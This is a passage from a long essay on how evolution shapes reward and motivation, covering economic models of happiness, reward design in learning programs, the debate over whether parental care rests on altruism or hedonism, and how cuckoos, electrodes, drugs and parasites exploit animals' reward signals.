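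In their simplest case, the animal picks a quantity x, and its fitness falls with the square of the distance between x and an unknown ideal. Let s be the ideal as ancestral experience indicates it, t the ideal as local evidence indicates it, and λ the share of the total precision that belongs to the ancestral information. The best choice is then the weighted average λs + (1 − λ)t. An animal that has seen only t will make this choice if it maximises

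utility = fitness − (λ ÷ (1 − λ)) × (x − s)²

Suppose the ancestral figure is 10, the local figure is 14 and λ is 0.75. The best choice is then 11. An animal that cared only about fitness would choose 14, its best guess. The extra term makes an animal dislike moving away from 10, so it chooses 11 without knowing why. If the ancestral information were worthless, the extra term would be zero and the animal would care only about fitness.

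Rayo and Robson illustrate the weighting with a hike across Baffin Island. Rivers are the greater danger overall because a hiker has to cross so many of them, but hikers worry more about polar bears. Inherited fear can be enough to guide people's response to a large animal with fangs, since they rarely have a good reason to approach one. But hikers often have good reasons to cross a river, so it is better to leave that decision to their own judgement.

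In both models, an animal does better if it wants food as well as offspring, but it doesn't need to want a feeling. A monkey that wanted figs for their own sake would fit the equations as well as one that wanted the pleasure of eating them.

### Happiness as a measuring instrument

If feelings do guide choices, they do so within a limited range. Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, use this limit to explain why people get used to good fortune. They assume that happiness has a maximum and a minimum, and that an animal can't tell two options apart if the difference in expected happiness is too small. Because happiness is bounded, selection can't make every difference noticeable by making happiness rise more steeply, so it has to use the available range where it helps most.

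Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 1 and nobody notices differences below 0.1. If happiness rises evenly as a day's harvest goes from 0 to 100 kilograms of fruit, two trees that yield 48 and 53 kilograms feel the same, since they differ by only 0.05. If the whole range covers harvests from 40 to 60 kilograms, the difference is 0.25 and the better tree is obvious. But then all harvests below 40 kilograms feel equally bad, and all harvests above 60 feel equally good. This does little harm if such harvests are rare, but when conditions change, the range has to shift, which Rayo and Becker compare to a pupil opening in the dark.

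In the model, the harvest depends on both choice and luck. The best scale is a single step, with happiness at its maximum if the harvest reaches a benchmark and at its minimum otherwise. As the smallest noticeable difference shrinks towards zero, the benchmark approaches the average harvest of an animal that chooses as well as possible. The step becomes a smoother curve if extreme feelings themselves strain the body.

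The benchmark should use whatever predicts today's harvest. If good and bad conditions tend to persist, yesterday's harvest is a good predictor, and the animal gets used to what it has. If neighbours share the same weather, their harvest reveals how much of the result was due to the weather. When both hold, the best benchmark is

today's benchmark = my last harvest + (neighbours' average today − neighbours' last average)

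Suppose everyone gathered 10 kilograms of fruit yesterday, and today I gather 12 while my neighbours average 13. My benchmark is 10 + 13 − 10 = 13, so I am unhappy even though I have more fruit than yesterday. If everyone gathers the same amounts tomorrow, my benchmark falls to 12 + 13 − 13 = 12, and I am content again because I have got used to my neighbours' success as well as my own.

Rayo and Becker connect this to surveys in which, once people's basic needs are met, relative income affects reported happiness much more than absolute income. These findings give the model some support, but they are a weak test because Rayo and Becker built it to explain habituation and comparison with others. The model also makes the less obvious prediction that a neighbour who has always been rich should bother us less than one who has just become rich.

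Making happiness the goal also creates a problem in this model. When everyone chooses well, happiness depends only on luck, and its average stays the same however much fruit people gather. Someone who cared about lifetime happiness and understood habituation might even gather less today to lower tomorrow's benchmark. Rayo and Becker suggest two ways around this. People may not foresee that they will adapt, as psychologists have found, or the benchmark may depend on what a person could have achieved, in which case gathering less doesn't lower it. Psychologists also report that people routinely choose as if outcomes will feel better than they do. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, similarly propose that this mismatch may be useful, because correctly anticipating how feelings will adjust would distort decisions whose benefits come over time.

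### Searching for the best reward

Simulations allow a more direct comparison between rewards. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) distinguished the reward a program learns from and the fitness by which an outside observer judges its life. Designers of learning programs usually treat these as the same thing. Separating them let the researchers try many reward functions, have the program learn under each, and see which produced the greatest fitness.

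One of their simulated worlds was a small grid with food in one place and water in another. The program's fitness depended only on how much of the time it was not hungry, but it couldn't eat while it was thirsty, so water mattered only because it made eating possible. Rewards that took both hunger and thirst into account did better than the obvious reward, which copied the fitness measure by rewarding the program only for not being hungry. A penalty for thirst gave the program useful feedback as soon as it drank, whereas with the obvious reward it had to discover that drinking now would let it eat later, after it had walked to the food.

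This is the same advantage that fatty food has in Yudkowsky's example, but here an actual learner produced it. It depends on the learner's limits, since a program with unlimited time could have worked out the value of water from the food alone. Natural selection may also search for rewards less well than Singh and colleagues did, because it can get stuck with one that is only better than its close variants.

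### Trading warmth against food

An animal that finds food, water and warmth rewarding needs some way to choose when they conflict. The behavioural biologists David McFarland and Richard Sibly argued in 1975 that since an animal can't do incompatible things at once, its tendencies to act must at some point compete on a single scale. The physiologist Michel Cabanac later proposed that pleasure is that scale, and called it the common currency. On his view, an animal weighs the discomfort of the cold against the pleasure of a meal and does whatever gives the best balance of the two.

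Cabanac and a colleague tested the idea on rats in the early 1980s. The rats had ordinary laboratory food in a warm shelter, and could get other food by going out into severe cold. They went out when the food there was tasty enough, and tended to stay in when it was less appealing. A common scale would produce this behaviour if, for example, ordinary food scored 3, the cold −4 and the better food 8. Going out would then score 4, more than the 3 for staying, so the rat would go. If the food outside scored only 6, going out would score 2 and the rat would stay.

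The experiment is good evidence that rats trade warmth against taste. It is weaker evidence that they do so by comparing pleasure, because the researchers observed only where the rats went. A brain could compare the options through signals that are never felt.

### Goods that don't add up

A single scale can also lose information that the animal needs. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, were replying to the claim that maximising one number, a scalar reward, is enough to produce intelligence. They point out that if the number is a weighted sum of several goods, there can be good compromises that no choice of weights will ever select. Take an animal that has to settle in one place for the winter and will die unless it gets at least 3 units each of food and warmth:

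| Place | Food | Warmth | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakeside | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Cave | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Wood | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Only the wood keeps the animal alive. But as long as the animal's weights on food and warmth add up to 1, the wood scores 4 and one of the other places scores at least 5.

Separate signals also help an animal adapt when its needs change. An animal that has tracked food and water separately already knows where to go when it becomes thirsty, while one that has learned only the total value of each place must start again. Vamplew and colleagues describe this advantage in learning programs, and argue that animals, too, have many separate objectives. Salt, for example, triggers taste receptors, gut signals and detectors of blood concentration. They also say that pain and hunger can't share one signal, because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can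 wait for days. That is less convincing, since a single scale could give pain a high score immediately and raise the score for hunger as the days pass.

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) accept that a formula can combine several drives into one number, even when their weights vary with circumstances. But they argue that many drives are hard to combine this way because they set limits to stay within, not quantities to maximise. Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible while keeping its average daily risk of death at or below 1%, and each day of foraging brings 10 units of food and a 2% risk. It should forage on half of the days. A reward that adds up food and subtracts a fixed penalty for risk can't pick out this answer. If the penalty is small, the animal should always forage, and if it is large, it should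 never forage. At the one penalty where the food exactly offsets the risk, every frequency is equally good.

Real animals may not have drives of exactly this kind. Selection sets no fixed limit on risk, and an animal that takes slightly more risk for much more food may leave more young. The body does have limits, such as a lethal temperature, but a score that falls steeply near the limit can represent them. In the winter example, scoring each place by whichever good is scarcer would pick the wood. Both arguments count against a fixed weighted sum, and the case for keeping signals separate while learning is stronger still. But neither shows that an animal can do without any comparison when it has to act.

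Some evidence suggests that brains use separate signals. Hamidi and Deacon cite recent work in which different dopamine neurons, which are central to learning from reward, responded to errors in predicting different features rather than to one uniform error. They also cite simulations in which agents with several competing "selves" coped better with complex, changing environments than agents with a single reward. This suggests that if the brain converts these signals into a common currency, it does so late in the process.

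### A hierarchy of stand-ins for selection

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) uses the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of a vicarious selector to describe how such a collection of signals could have built up. A vicarious selector is a mechanism inside an organism that rejects harmful actions before natural selection eliminates the organism. For example, a bitter taste can make an animal spit out a berry that might otherwise have killed it. Even bacteria have such mechanisms, since they change direction when they sense that food is getting scarcer or poison more concentrated.

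Selectors that evolved later tend to be more abstract and to look further ahead. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, but an animal that can imagine the pain avoids the bush altogether. The newer selector, imagination, relies on the older one and acts sooner. Every selector is a proxy and can fail, as when a poisonous fruit tastes sweet. Heylighen argues that evolution has compensated by adding more selectors, which support and correct one another.

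In his account, nothing adds the selectors' outputs into a single utility. Selectors work on different problems and over different lengths of time, and in humans their conflicts are settled by something like a discussion in conscious thought. This describes an animal with many separate regulators better than a single running total would, but it explains less about how the conflicts are resolved. A rat that needs both food and warmth must still either leave its shelter or stay, and McFarland and Sibly wanted to explain how one need comes to outweigh the other.

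### Whether the signals have to be felt

Most of these arguments would hold for an animal that felt nothing. Delayed feedback is a reason to have a quick signal, whether or not the signal is pleasant. In the simulation by Singh and colleagues, the reward was a number in a program. In the models of inherited and local information, utility only ranks options. Rayo and Becker write about happiness, but they apply the same reasoning to a voltmeter that someone adjusts to the voltage at hand. Cabanac's proposal is explicitly about pleasure, but a brain that felt nothing would have the same need to compare food with warmth.

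Oren Kolodny, Roy Moyal and Shimon Edelman took up this difficulty in 2021. They accepted that a reward function can tie motivation to outcomes without any feeling, as it does in engineered learning systems, and looked for a function specific to pain. In their proposal, different parts of the brain, which they call actors, bid for control of behaviour. If bidding carried no penalty, the parts concerned with food and safety could both bid as high as possible every time, and the bids would not show which need was more urgent. Pain, they suggest, reflects a penalty that the system imposes on the bidders. Because the penalty discourages exaggeration, bids tend to reflect actual need, and the brain can learn and choose better.

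Biologists use similar reasoning to explain why signals between animals are reliable when faking them would put the faker at a disadvantage. This reasoning applies less easily to parts of one brain, which share the same genes and so gain no evolutionary advantage by cheating each other. They might still exaggerate if each learned from its own success in winning control, but whether brains work that way is an empirical question. The brain could also discourage exaggeration without pain, for example by reducing an exaggerating part's influence over the next decision, so the proposal needs a further reason why the brain should use pain instead.

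## The argument that direct valuing is more reliable

The models of appetite give no reason to prefer either design. In *Unto Others* (1998), Sober and Wilson argued that selection would favour direct valuing at least in human parents. They thought a parent who wants her child to be well will look after it more reliably than one who wants only to feel good. They concluded that natural selection is unlikely to have given people purely selfish motives.

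Parental care suits the argument because it avoids a separate dispute in biology. Biologists call an act altruistic if it lowers the actor's fitness and raises another's, and they disagree about whether selection can favour such acts. In the psychological sense, an act is altruistic if an ultimate desire for someone else's well-being motivates it. When Ruth gets up at three in the morning to feed her baby, she is an altruist only in the psychological sense. Feeding her baby helps to spread her genes, so it is uncontroversial that selection could favour it.

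### Three designs for a parent

Sober and Wilson assume that human parents help their children because of what they desire, and they compare three ways those desires could be designed. A parent could want the child's welfare for its own sake, as Ruth does. A parent could want only pleasure and freedom from pain, as Tom does, but feel good when the child does well and bad when it does badly. Or a parent could have both motives, which they call pluralism.

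They judge the designs by availability, reliability and energy use. Availability matters because selection can spread a trait only if some ancestors already had it. They see no reason to think that Ruth's design was less available than Tom's or used more energy, so they base their case on reliability, meaning how dependably the parent helps when the child needs it.

Turner's argument about the genome doesn't show that either mechanism was more available to evolution than the other. Tom has to feel distress when he believes his child is in danger, and genes would have as much trouble attaching distress to that learned belief as attaching a desire to it.

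Sober and Wilson show why directness helps with the analogy of a simple organism that has to find water with the right level of oxygen. The organism could detect oxygen directly, or indirectly by detecting depth, which works as long as oxygen varies with depth. If the two detectors are equally accurate, the direct design does better, because even a perfect depth detector misleads the organism wherever depth doesn't indicate the oxygen level.

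The analogy depends on the detectors being equally accurate. If depth were much easier to detect than oxygen, the indirect design could be more reliable. Sweetness is presumably a useful proxy for energy because it is easier to detect. Parents are different, because Tom's distress follows from his belief that his child is in danger rather than replacing it. Any error in the belief therefore carries over to the distress, which can add further errors.

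### Counting the links

To illustrate how much the extra steps might matter, suppose that when a child is in danger, the parent comes to believe it 95% of the time, and that each later link also works 95% of the time. Ruth needs one more link, a desire that turns the belief into action. Tom needs two more, distress at the belief and a belief that helping will end the distress.

| Design | Calculation | Chance of helping |
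|---|---|---|
| Direct desire | 0.95 × 0.95 | about 0.90 |
| Hedonistic route | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 | about 0.86 |
| Both, if independent after the shared belief | 0.95 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.0975) | about 0.945 |

In the last row, 0.05 is the chance that the direct desire fails and 0.0975 is the chance that at least one of Tom's two extra links fails. A parent with both motives fails to act on the belief only when both happen. In 1,000 emergencies, Ruth would fail to help about 98 times, Tom about 143 times and the parent with both motives about 55 times.

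In 50 of those 55 failures, the parent never realises that the child is in danger. All three designs depend on that belief, so no motive can prevent these failures, and no design's chance of helping can exceed 0.95. Anyone who can convince a parent that the child is safe can therefore stop the parent from helping under any of the three designs. If Ruth noticed danger 99% of the time instead of 95%, her chance of helping would rise to about 0.94, which is nearly as much as a second motive would raise it.

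The second motive also helps less if the two routes tend to fail together. For example, exhaustion might dull both Ruth's distress and her concern. Sober and Wilson's argument that pluralism is more reliable than hedonism alone requires only that the two routes be partly independent. They also point out that evolution often produces backup systems, as engineers do.

In the most detailed criticism, *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, Stich (2006) replies that backups use resources and that organisms often evolve without them. People have one heart and one liver, and a small stroke can disable a person. In the invented example, adding the second motive to Ruth's desire would save about 43 more children in every 1,000 emergencies. Whether that benefit is large enough depends on the resources the second motive would use, which Sober and Wilson don't estimate. It may use few, since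 parents need pain and pleasure for other purposes anyway.

### Where the hedonistic route could break

Stich distinguishes two forms of the hedonistic route. The calculation above assumes what he calls current-pain hedonism, in which the child's need makes the parent feel bad, and the parent recognises the feeling and its cause and believes that helping will end it. In future-pain hedonism, the parent may not feel bad yet but believes she will if she doesn't help. This form doesn't need the distress link, so with the same invented numbers it works 90% of the time, as often as the direct desire. The argument therefore requires evidence that the hedonist's links are especially likely to fail, as well as that there are more of them.

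Sober and Wilson thought that a parent who believed their child was doing badly would sometimes fail to feel distress. The feelings would also need to be the right strength. If chocolate ice cream or a head massage gave the parent more pleasure than seeing the child thrive, the parent would choose those instead. Sober and Wilson suspected that getting this right would take tricky engineering.

Stich answers that selection has solved the same problems elsewhere. Fear, for example, has to follow from a belief that one is in danger, and a tiger on the path has to cause much more fear than the thought of stubbing a toe while running away. Ruth's design needs tuning too. As the philosopher Edouard Machery pointed out to Stich, she has other ultimate desires, and her desire for her child's welfare has to be strong enough to outweigh them when it should.

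Fear shows that selection can attach feelings of suitable strength to beliefs. But it is weaker evidence for hedonism, because a frightened animal may run without wanting its fear to end. The fear could directly cause it to run, or make it want to be somewhere safe.

Stich takes another of Sober and Wilson's arguments more seriously. Suppose Tom gets up night after night to feed the baby and feels as miserable as before. People tend to lose an instrumental desire when satisfying it doesn't bring the result they wanted. Sober and Wilson say Tom's desire to help would last only if he were "trapped by an unalterable illusion".

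Stich thinks this is too quick, because what Tom learns depends on how he explains what went wrong. If he decides that he fed the baby when it needed changing, he will change it next time and still believe that helping brings relief. But Tom, unlike Ruth, depends on that belief, and he could lose it through experience, misleading evidence or a theory he picks up from someone else. He would then look after the baby only by accident, which would do far more damage than an occasional night when he feels no distress and the baby misses a feed.

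### A belief that evidence can't change

Stich calls this a powerful and original argument for altruism, but he thinks a hedonist can answer it. Tom's link between helping and feeling better could be what Stich calls a sub-doxastic state rather than an ordinary belief. Such a state plays a role in reasoning much as a belief does, but it is hard to change by argument or evidence, and the person usually can't observe it in himself.

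One of his examples is grammar. According to Noam Chomsky, speakers follow rules they can't state, and even completely mistaken ideas about those rules don't change how they talk. Another example is the innate assumptions about physical objects that the psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke attribute to young children. Many people later learn theories that contradict these assumptions, but according to Carey and Spelke, the assumptions persist and still affect how people perform in experiments.

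If "I will feel bad unless I help my child" were a state of this kind, it would be encapsulated, so no run of bad nights would remove it. Tom's desire to help would still be instrumental, because he would have it only to serve his desire for pleasure, but it would be as secure as Ruth's. In the invented example, a link that never fails raises current-pain hedonism from 0.86 to 0.90, the same as direct valuing. Stich claims only that Sober and Wilson haven't ruled out the possibility that parents are hedonists.

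How well this works depends on which belief is rigid. Suppose Tom is a current-pain hedonist who can't stop believing that helping will end his distress. If somebody offers him earplugs, his belief doesn't rule out that they would end it too, with less effort. But if he is instead a future-pain hedonist who can't stop believing that he will feel bad unless he helps, he will refuse the earplugs, as Ruth does. So the hedonist needs a rigid belief that nothing can substitute for helping, which is a stronger requirement than a rigid belief that helping brings relief.

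Nobody has shown that parents have such a state, and it may be harder for genes to specify than Stich's precedents. Rules about solid objects can apply to visual input, whereas a rule about one's own child and one's own future feelings uses two learned concepts, which is Turner's difficulty again. A parent might learn the rule and it might then become fixed, as the gosling's picture of its mother does, but learning it would require reliable experience.

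The philosopher Armin Schulz defended Sober and Wilson in *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism* (2011). He argues that some of Stich's objections rest on a confusion and that the others are too weak to support all of Stich's conclusions. He still finds Sober and Wilson's case compelling. That seems too generous to the reliability argument taken alone, since a rigid belief of the right sort would remove the difference in reliability it depends on. But it is fair to ask hedonists for some evidence that such a belief exists.

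### Motives that produce the same behaviour

Other critics turned Sober and Wilson's own reasoning against them. Before making their evolutionary argument, the two had argued that psychological experiments couldn't settle the matter. The psychologist Daniel Batson had found that people who felt strong empathy for someone in need tended to help even when they could easily avoid the unpleasant situation. Sober and Wilson replied that these people might have helped to avoid feeling guilty afterwards. If an experiment ruled out guilt, a hedonist could suggest some other internal reward, such as a warm feeling. (Batson answered in 2000 that experiments had already ruled out the selfish explanations they proposed.)

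The philosopher Gilbert Harman objected in the same year that Sober and Wilson's case that experiments can't refute hedonism weakens their case that evolutionary arguments can. To show that hedonism survives any psychological evidence, they would need a general procedure for turning any account of motivation into a hedonistic one. But they could then apply that procedure to Ruth and get a hedonist who looks after her child exactly as she does.

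Brunero (2002), in *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations*, imagines such a parent. Sober and Wilson describe an altruistic parent as one who acts if and only if she believes that the act will best improve her children's welfare. Brunero's parent follows the same instruction, but only because following it lets her avoid guilt or enjoy warm feelings. He calls this design EGO-ALT. He argues that natural selection works on behaviour, so it would not favour the altruist over EGO-ALT. If Sober and Wilson insist that the two would behave differently, psychologists could look for the difference in experiments, which could settle the question after all.

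In practice, selection can respond to differences that an experiment would miss. In the invented example, Ruth helps in about 90% of emergencies and Tom in about 86%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need to observe about 800 emergencies for each kind of parent and know beforehand which parents were which. Over many generations, a difference of that size in children's survival could matter a great deal. This answers Brunero's point about experiments, but it doesn't rule out EGO-ALT, which by definition behaves just as the altruist does.

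Brunero's other argument helps more because it bears on whether EGO-ALT is really selfish. He distinguishes two ways a desire can serve as a means. Alice wants her father to be healthy because she believes his health will make her mother happy, so she treats his health as a means. Barry also wants his father to be healthy, and having this desire gives Barry a warm feeling, but he may not have noticed the connection and may not be seeking the feeling. The explanation of Alice's desire shows what she ultimately wants, whereas the explanation of Barry's shows only that one mental state causes another.

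Sober and Wilson compare people who help for internal rewards to a heroin addict who can get the drug only by helping others. Brunero replies that the addict is like Alice, since he helps because he believes it will get him heroin. Someone who helps and then feels good is usually more like Barry. A hedonist could claim that Barry also wants his concern for his father to be a means to pleasant feelings. But Sober and Wilson classify a desire as selfish or altruistic by what it is about, and a desire about one's own desires is always about oneself. Brunero argues that appealing to such desires therefore makes altruism impossible by definition, so no evidence could bear on whether it exists.

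His distinction is close to Garson's distinction between wanting pleasure and having desires that pleasure sustains. It divides EGO-ALT into two cases. If the parent helps because she believes that helping will make her feel good, she is a hedonist like Tom, and new evidence could destroy her motive unless the belief is rigid in the way Stich suggests. If good feelings only sustain her desire to help, she is like Ruth and has a value trained by reward.

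Rosas (2002), in *Psychological and Evolutionary Evidence for Altruism*, agrees that Sober and Wilson treat psychological and evolutionary evidence inconsistently. Rosas argues that Batson's experiments and the reliability argument rely on the same everyday assumptions about how people act on their desires. One is that people who want something only as a means will drop it when it stops serving their end or when an easier means appears. Batson gave people an easier means, escape, and observed whether they still helped. Sober and Wilson imagine a parent for whom helping no longer serves his end and predict that he will stop. Anyone who trusts this reasoning about ancestral parents has some reason to trust it about people in a laboratory, so the charge of inconsistency could strengthen the experimental case for altruism as much as it weakens the evolutionary one.

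### The effort of working out what to do

Schulz (2013), in *Altruism, Egoism, or Neither*, describes the difficulty as an impasse, because selfish designs can evolve to match the behaviour of altruistic ones. His later paper, *Altruism, egoism, or neither* (2016), compares the designs by cognitive efficiency, the mental effort it takes to reach a decision. Even if Ruth and Tom always do the same thing, selection can favour the one who decides with less effort. Schulz argues that organisms often face pressure to move away from purely selfish motives for helping.

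When Ruth's child has a fever, she has to work out what would help most. Tom has to work that out too, and also derive a desire to help from his desire for pleasure. The extra effort could matter when a parent has to act at once or makes many such decisions a day.

It is hard to judge how much thought Ruth saves. She also wants food and sleep, so she has to weigh them against her child's needs, whereas Tom can compare everything by how it will make him feel. Sober and Wilson would reply that Tom's single goal is simple only because his beliefs about how to reach it are complicated. Saving thought also doesn't favour altruism in particular, since a reflex to pick up a crying infant would take less thought than either desire, although it would be little use in choosing a treatment for fever.

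Tom could save effort by storing the conclusion that he should help instead of deriving it each time. But a stored desire can outlast the reason for it. Stich (2016), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, imagines a teenager who runs every day because he hopes to make the Olympic team. He later realises that he will never be fast enough and no longer thinks running is a good way to get anything else he wants, but he still wants to run every day. Stich says the desire has become ultimate. This should happen often unless the brain remembers why it formed each desire and deletes the desire when the reason goes. So a hedonist who stored conclusions in this way could come to value things directly.

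The evolutionary argument survives only in a conditional form. If a parent's care depends on a belief about her own feelings, and she could lose that belief, selection should favour a desire that doesn't depend on it. Even when rigid beliefs make a selfish motive equally dependable, Ruth can have an advantage if her design takes less effort to run. Both points make it less likely that reward seeking is the only motive evolution produced, though neither shows that most parents are like Ruth.

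### Altruism and other desires about the world

Sober and Wilson asked whether people are ever altruistic, a narrower question than whether people value anything beyond their own feelings. They chose hedonism as their opponent because they thought it the hardest form of egoism to refute. Other forms allow ultimate desires for one's own survival, wealth, power or prestige, and someone with such desires values states of the world without being an altruist. Some desires are also neither selfish nor altruistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* mentions Butler's example of revenge, along with the desires to preserve great art and to do one's duty.

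| What the person ultimately wants | Direct valuing? | Altruistic? |
|---|---|---|
| To feel pleasure | No | No |
| To be rich | Yes | No |
| That an enemy suffer | Yes | No |
| That a child be well | Yes | Yes |

The reliability argument can extend to direct valuing in general, because the desire doesn't have to be about somebody's welfare. A shepherd who wants the wolves gone is more reliably motivated to drive them off than one who wants relief from worrying about them, because the second shepherd must also believe that driving them off will bring relief. But the argument only explains why selection would favour desires whose satisfaction would have raised fitness, so it doesn't explain why anyone would want to preserve paintings.

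Stich suggests a different origin for some of these desires. He points out that Batson's participants were all American and nearly all college students, so even if they were altruists, altruism could be common in some cultures and rare in others. Building on work by the philosopher Chandra Sripada, he supposes that evolution gave people a mechanism for learning local norms and wanting to follow them for their own sake. People would then acquire ultimate desires to help others in the situations where their norms require it. History and culture would explain much of what people value, though Stich allows that a parent's desire for her child's welfare may be innate.

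According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gualtiero Piccinini and Schulz argued in 2019 that an ultimate desire for another's well-being can be altruistic even if the person acquired it through reward. They call this non-classical altruism, because the learning process evolved to benefit the learner. They have also argued that an unlearned desire to help is adaptive when the same desire is useful generation after generation, and that a learned one is adaptive when individuals can learn whom it is useful to help.

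A parent's concern for her child may be partly innate and partly learned. Babies in every generation have needed care, but Ruth has to learn which baby is hers. If reward teaches her to care about this one, the links that run through her feelings have to work while she is learning. Once she has the desire, she doesn't need to feel distress or expect relief each time in order to protect the baby from danger.

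## How reward signals are exploited

While Ruth is learning to care about her baby, she relies on its face and cry, so something else that looked and sounded the same might get the same care. Reed warblers face this risk from the common cuckoo, which sometimes lays an egg in their nest. The cuckoo chick pushes the warblers' eggs and young out of the nest, and the parents feed it until it is several times their weight.

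### False cues

In the late 1990s the biologists Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble investigated how a single cuckoo chick gets as much food as a whole brood of warblers. They found that warbler parents respond to how much open mouth they see and how fast the chicks call. A cuckoo's mouth is smaller than four warbler mouths together, though still large, but it compensates by calling so fast that it sounds like a nest full of chicks. When the researchers put a blackbird chick of similar size in the nest instead, the parents brought less food. When a loudspeaker beside the blackbird played cuckoo calls, they brought about as much as they would for a cuckoo.

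The cuckoo's trick works whether a warbler enjoys filling an open mouth or does it by something closer to reflex. In a nest without a cuckoo, a larger total area of open mouth and faster calls mean the chicks are hungrier.

A false cue can even be more effective than the real thing. Herring gull chicks get food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that they pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Biologists call such a cue a supernormal stimulus. A rule such as "the more red and the more contrast, the better" works well for a chick that sees only bills. Gull nests don't contain red rods, so selection didn't act on how chicks respond to them.

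People sometimes exploit their own reward signals. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, discuss aspartame, a sweetener that binds to the tongue's sweetness receptor and tastes about 200 times as sweet as sugar. It defeats the receptor's original purpose of finding energy-rich food, which is why dieters choose it. John and colleagues call this proxy appropriation, the use of a failed proxy at one level to serve a goal at a higher one. The higher goal can also be someone else's, and they suggest that some fast-food companies profit in this way from disrupted signals between gut and brain.

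### Electrodes and drugs

A false cue still has to work through the senses. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner bypassed the senses by implanting electrodes in rats' brains and letting each rat press a lever for a brief current. One rat, with its electrode in the septal area near the middle of the forebrain, pressed more than 7,500 times in 12 hours. It averaged 742 presses an hour while the lever worked and almost stopped when they switched off the current. Olds later put electrodes in the hypothalamus and saw rats press about 2,000 times an hour for a day or so, until they were exhausted. In a 1965 experiment, some rats that had one hour a day to press for either food or current chose the current and starved.

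This is the literal form of wireheading. A meal fills the stomach, which makes the next meal less attractive, but the current fills nothing.

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge later gave reasons to doubt that Olds and Milner had found the brain's pleasure centres, as many people had concluded. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can judge how much a rat likes a food separately from how hard it works to get it. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein used electrodes to make rats eat eagerly, and the rats showed no more signs of liking the food than before. Berridge distinguishes "wanting", the pull towards something, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. Following this work, John and colleagues associate dopamine with wanting. So an electrode could keep even a reward seeker like Tom pressing without giving him the pleasure he is after.

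Drugs can do much the same without surgery. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse and Berridge argued in 1997 that pure drugs and direct ways of taking them, such as injection, are too new for natural selection to have prepared us for them. A drug that produces good feelings falsely signals a benefit to the user's fitness. It can also increase wanting more than liking, which would explain why people keep taking drugs they no longer enjoy.

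John and colleagues describe how the damage builds up. Unexpected rewards normally trigger bursts of dopamine, which strengthen the connections behind whatever the animal has just done. Actions with stronger connections tend to get more of the animal's attention and time. Many addictive drugs interfere with dopamine directly, so the brain comes to overvalue taking the drug, regardless of its effect on the body. Repeated use also makes the brain less sensitive to dopamine, so the user needs a larger dose and everything else seems less worth doing.

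Reward strengthens good habits in the same way, so it isn't obvious what makes a drug a hijacker. The psychiatrist George Ainslie proposes an answer in a commentary on that article. Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, says that a reward hijacks us when the preference it produces is only temporary. One possible cause is that people overvalue whatever is close in time. A common formula for this is

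present value = reward ÷ (1 + k × delay)

Suppose k is 1 per day, a night's drinking is worth 6 and a clear head the next morning is worth 10. A week before, the drinking has a present value of 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 and the clear head 10 ÷ 9 = 1.11, so the person plans to stay sober. On the night, the drinking is worth 6 and the clear head 10 ÷ 2 = 5, so the person drinks, later regrets it and may do it again.

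This test identifies people who are in conflict with themselves, which is often what we mean by addiction. But it would not identify someone who steadily preferred a drug all their life, and Ainslie accepts that only an eventual loss of fitness would distinguish such a preference from a normal goal. The drug's signal would still be false in the way Nesse and Berridge describe, even though the person would not resist it.

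### A parasite that changes the response

*Toxoplasma gondii* is a single-celled parasite that can infect any warm-blooded animal but reproduces sexually only in cats. A parasite in a rat's brain would therefore benefit if a cat ate the rat. Rats normally avoid the smell of cats, even if they have never met one. *Predator Cat Odors Activate Sexual Arousal Pathways* (House, Vyas and Sapolsky, 2011) reported that infected rats approach the smell, and that it activates brain pathways involved in sexual arousal. If so, the parasite changes how the rat responds to a real cue, rather than imitating a cue or supplying a pleasure, and a better sense of smell would not protect the rat.

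Researchers dispute whether the change is specific to cats. House and colleagues said that infection does not affect how rats respond to the smell of other predators. Boillat, Hammoudi and colleagues (2020), in *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii*, found a much broader change in mice. Their infected mice approached an anaesthetised rat and readily touched an experimenter's hand. Bobcat urine attracted the mice when it was the only smell available, but when they could choose between smells, they spent extra time near those of fox and guinea pig and showed no special interest in bobcat. Mice with more brain cysts behaved more abnormally, and parasite strains that left few cysts had little effect. Boillat and colleagues therefore attribute the change to brain inflammation rather than to a mechanism that targets the fear of cats.

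The newest evidence partly supports the older view. The parasite has genes for an enzyme used in making dopamine, and *The role of parasite-produced dopamine in Toxoplasma gondii-altered host behaviour* (Calvo-Urbano, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on rats infected with strains engineered to produce different amounts of this enzyme. Infected rats spent more time than uninfected rats in the part of the pen that smelled of cat, and the time rose with the amount of enzyme. But the ordinary wild strain, which makes a normal amount, had the strongest effect. The researchers suggest that genetic engineering weakens parasites in general. That is reasonable, but the case for the enzyme then depends on comparing the three engineered strains, in groups of 11 to 15 rats. The high-enzyme group clearly differed from the other two, which did not clearly differ from each other.

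Calvo-Urbano and colleagues also argue that mice are a poor test because infection often makes them ill, whereas the rats in their study stayed healthy. Illness could explain why two earlier mouse studies found no link between the enzyme and behaviour. It might also explain the general loss of fear that Boillat and colleagues observed, although nobody has shown this.

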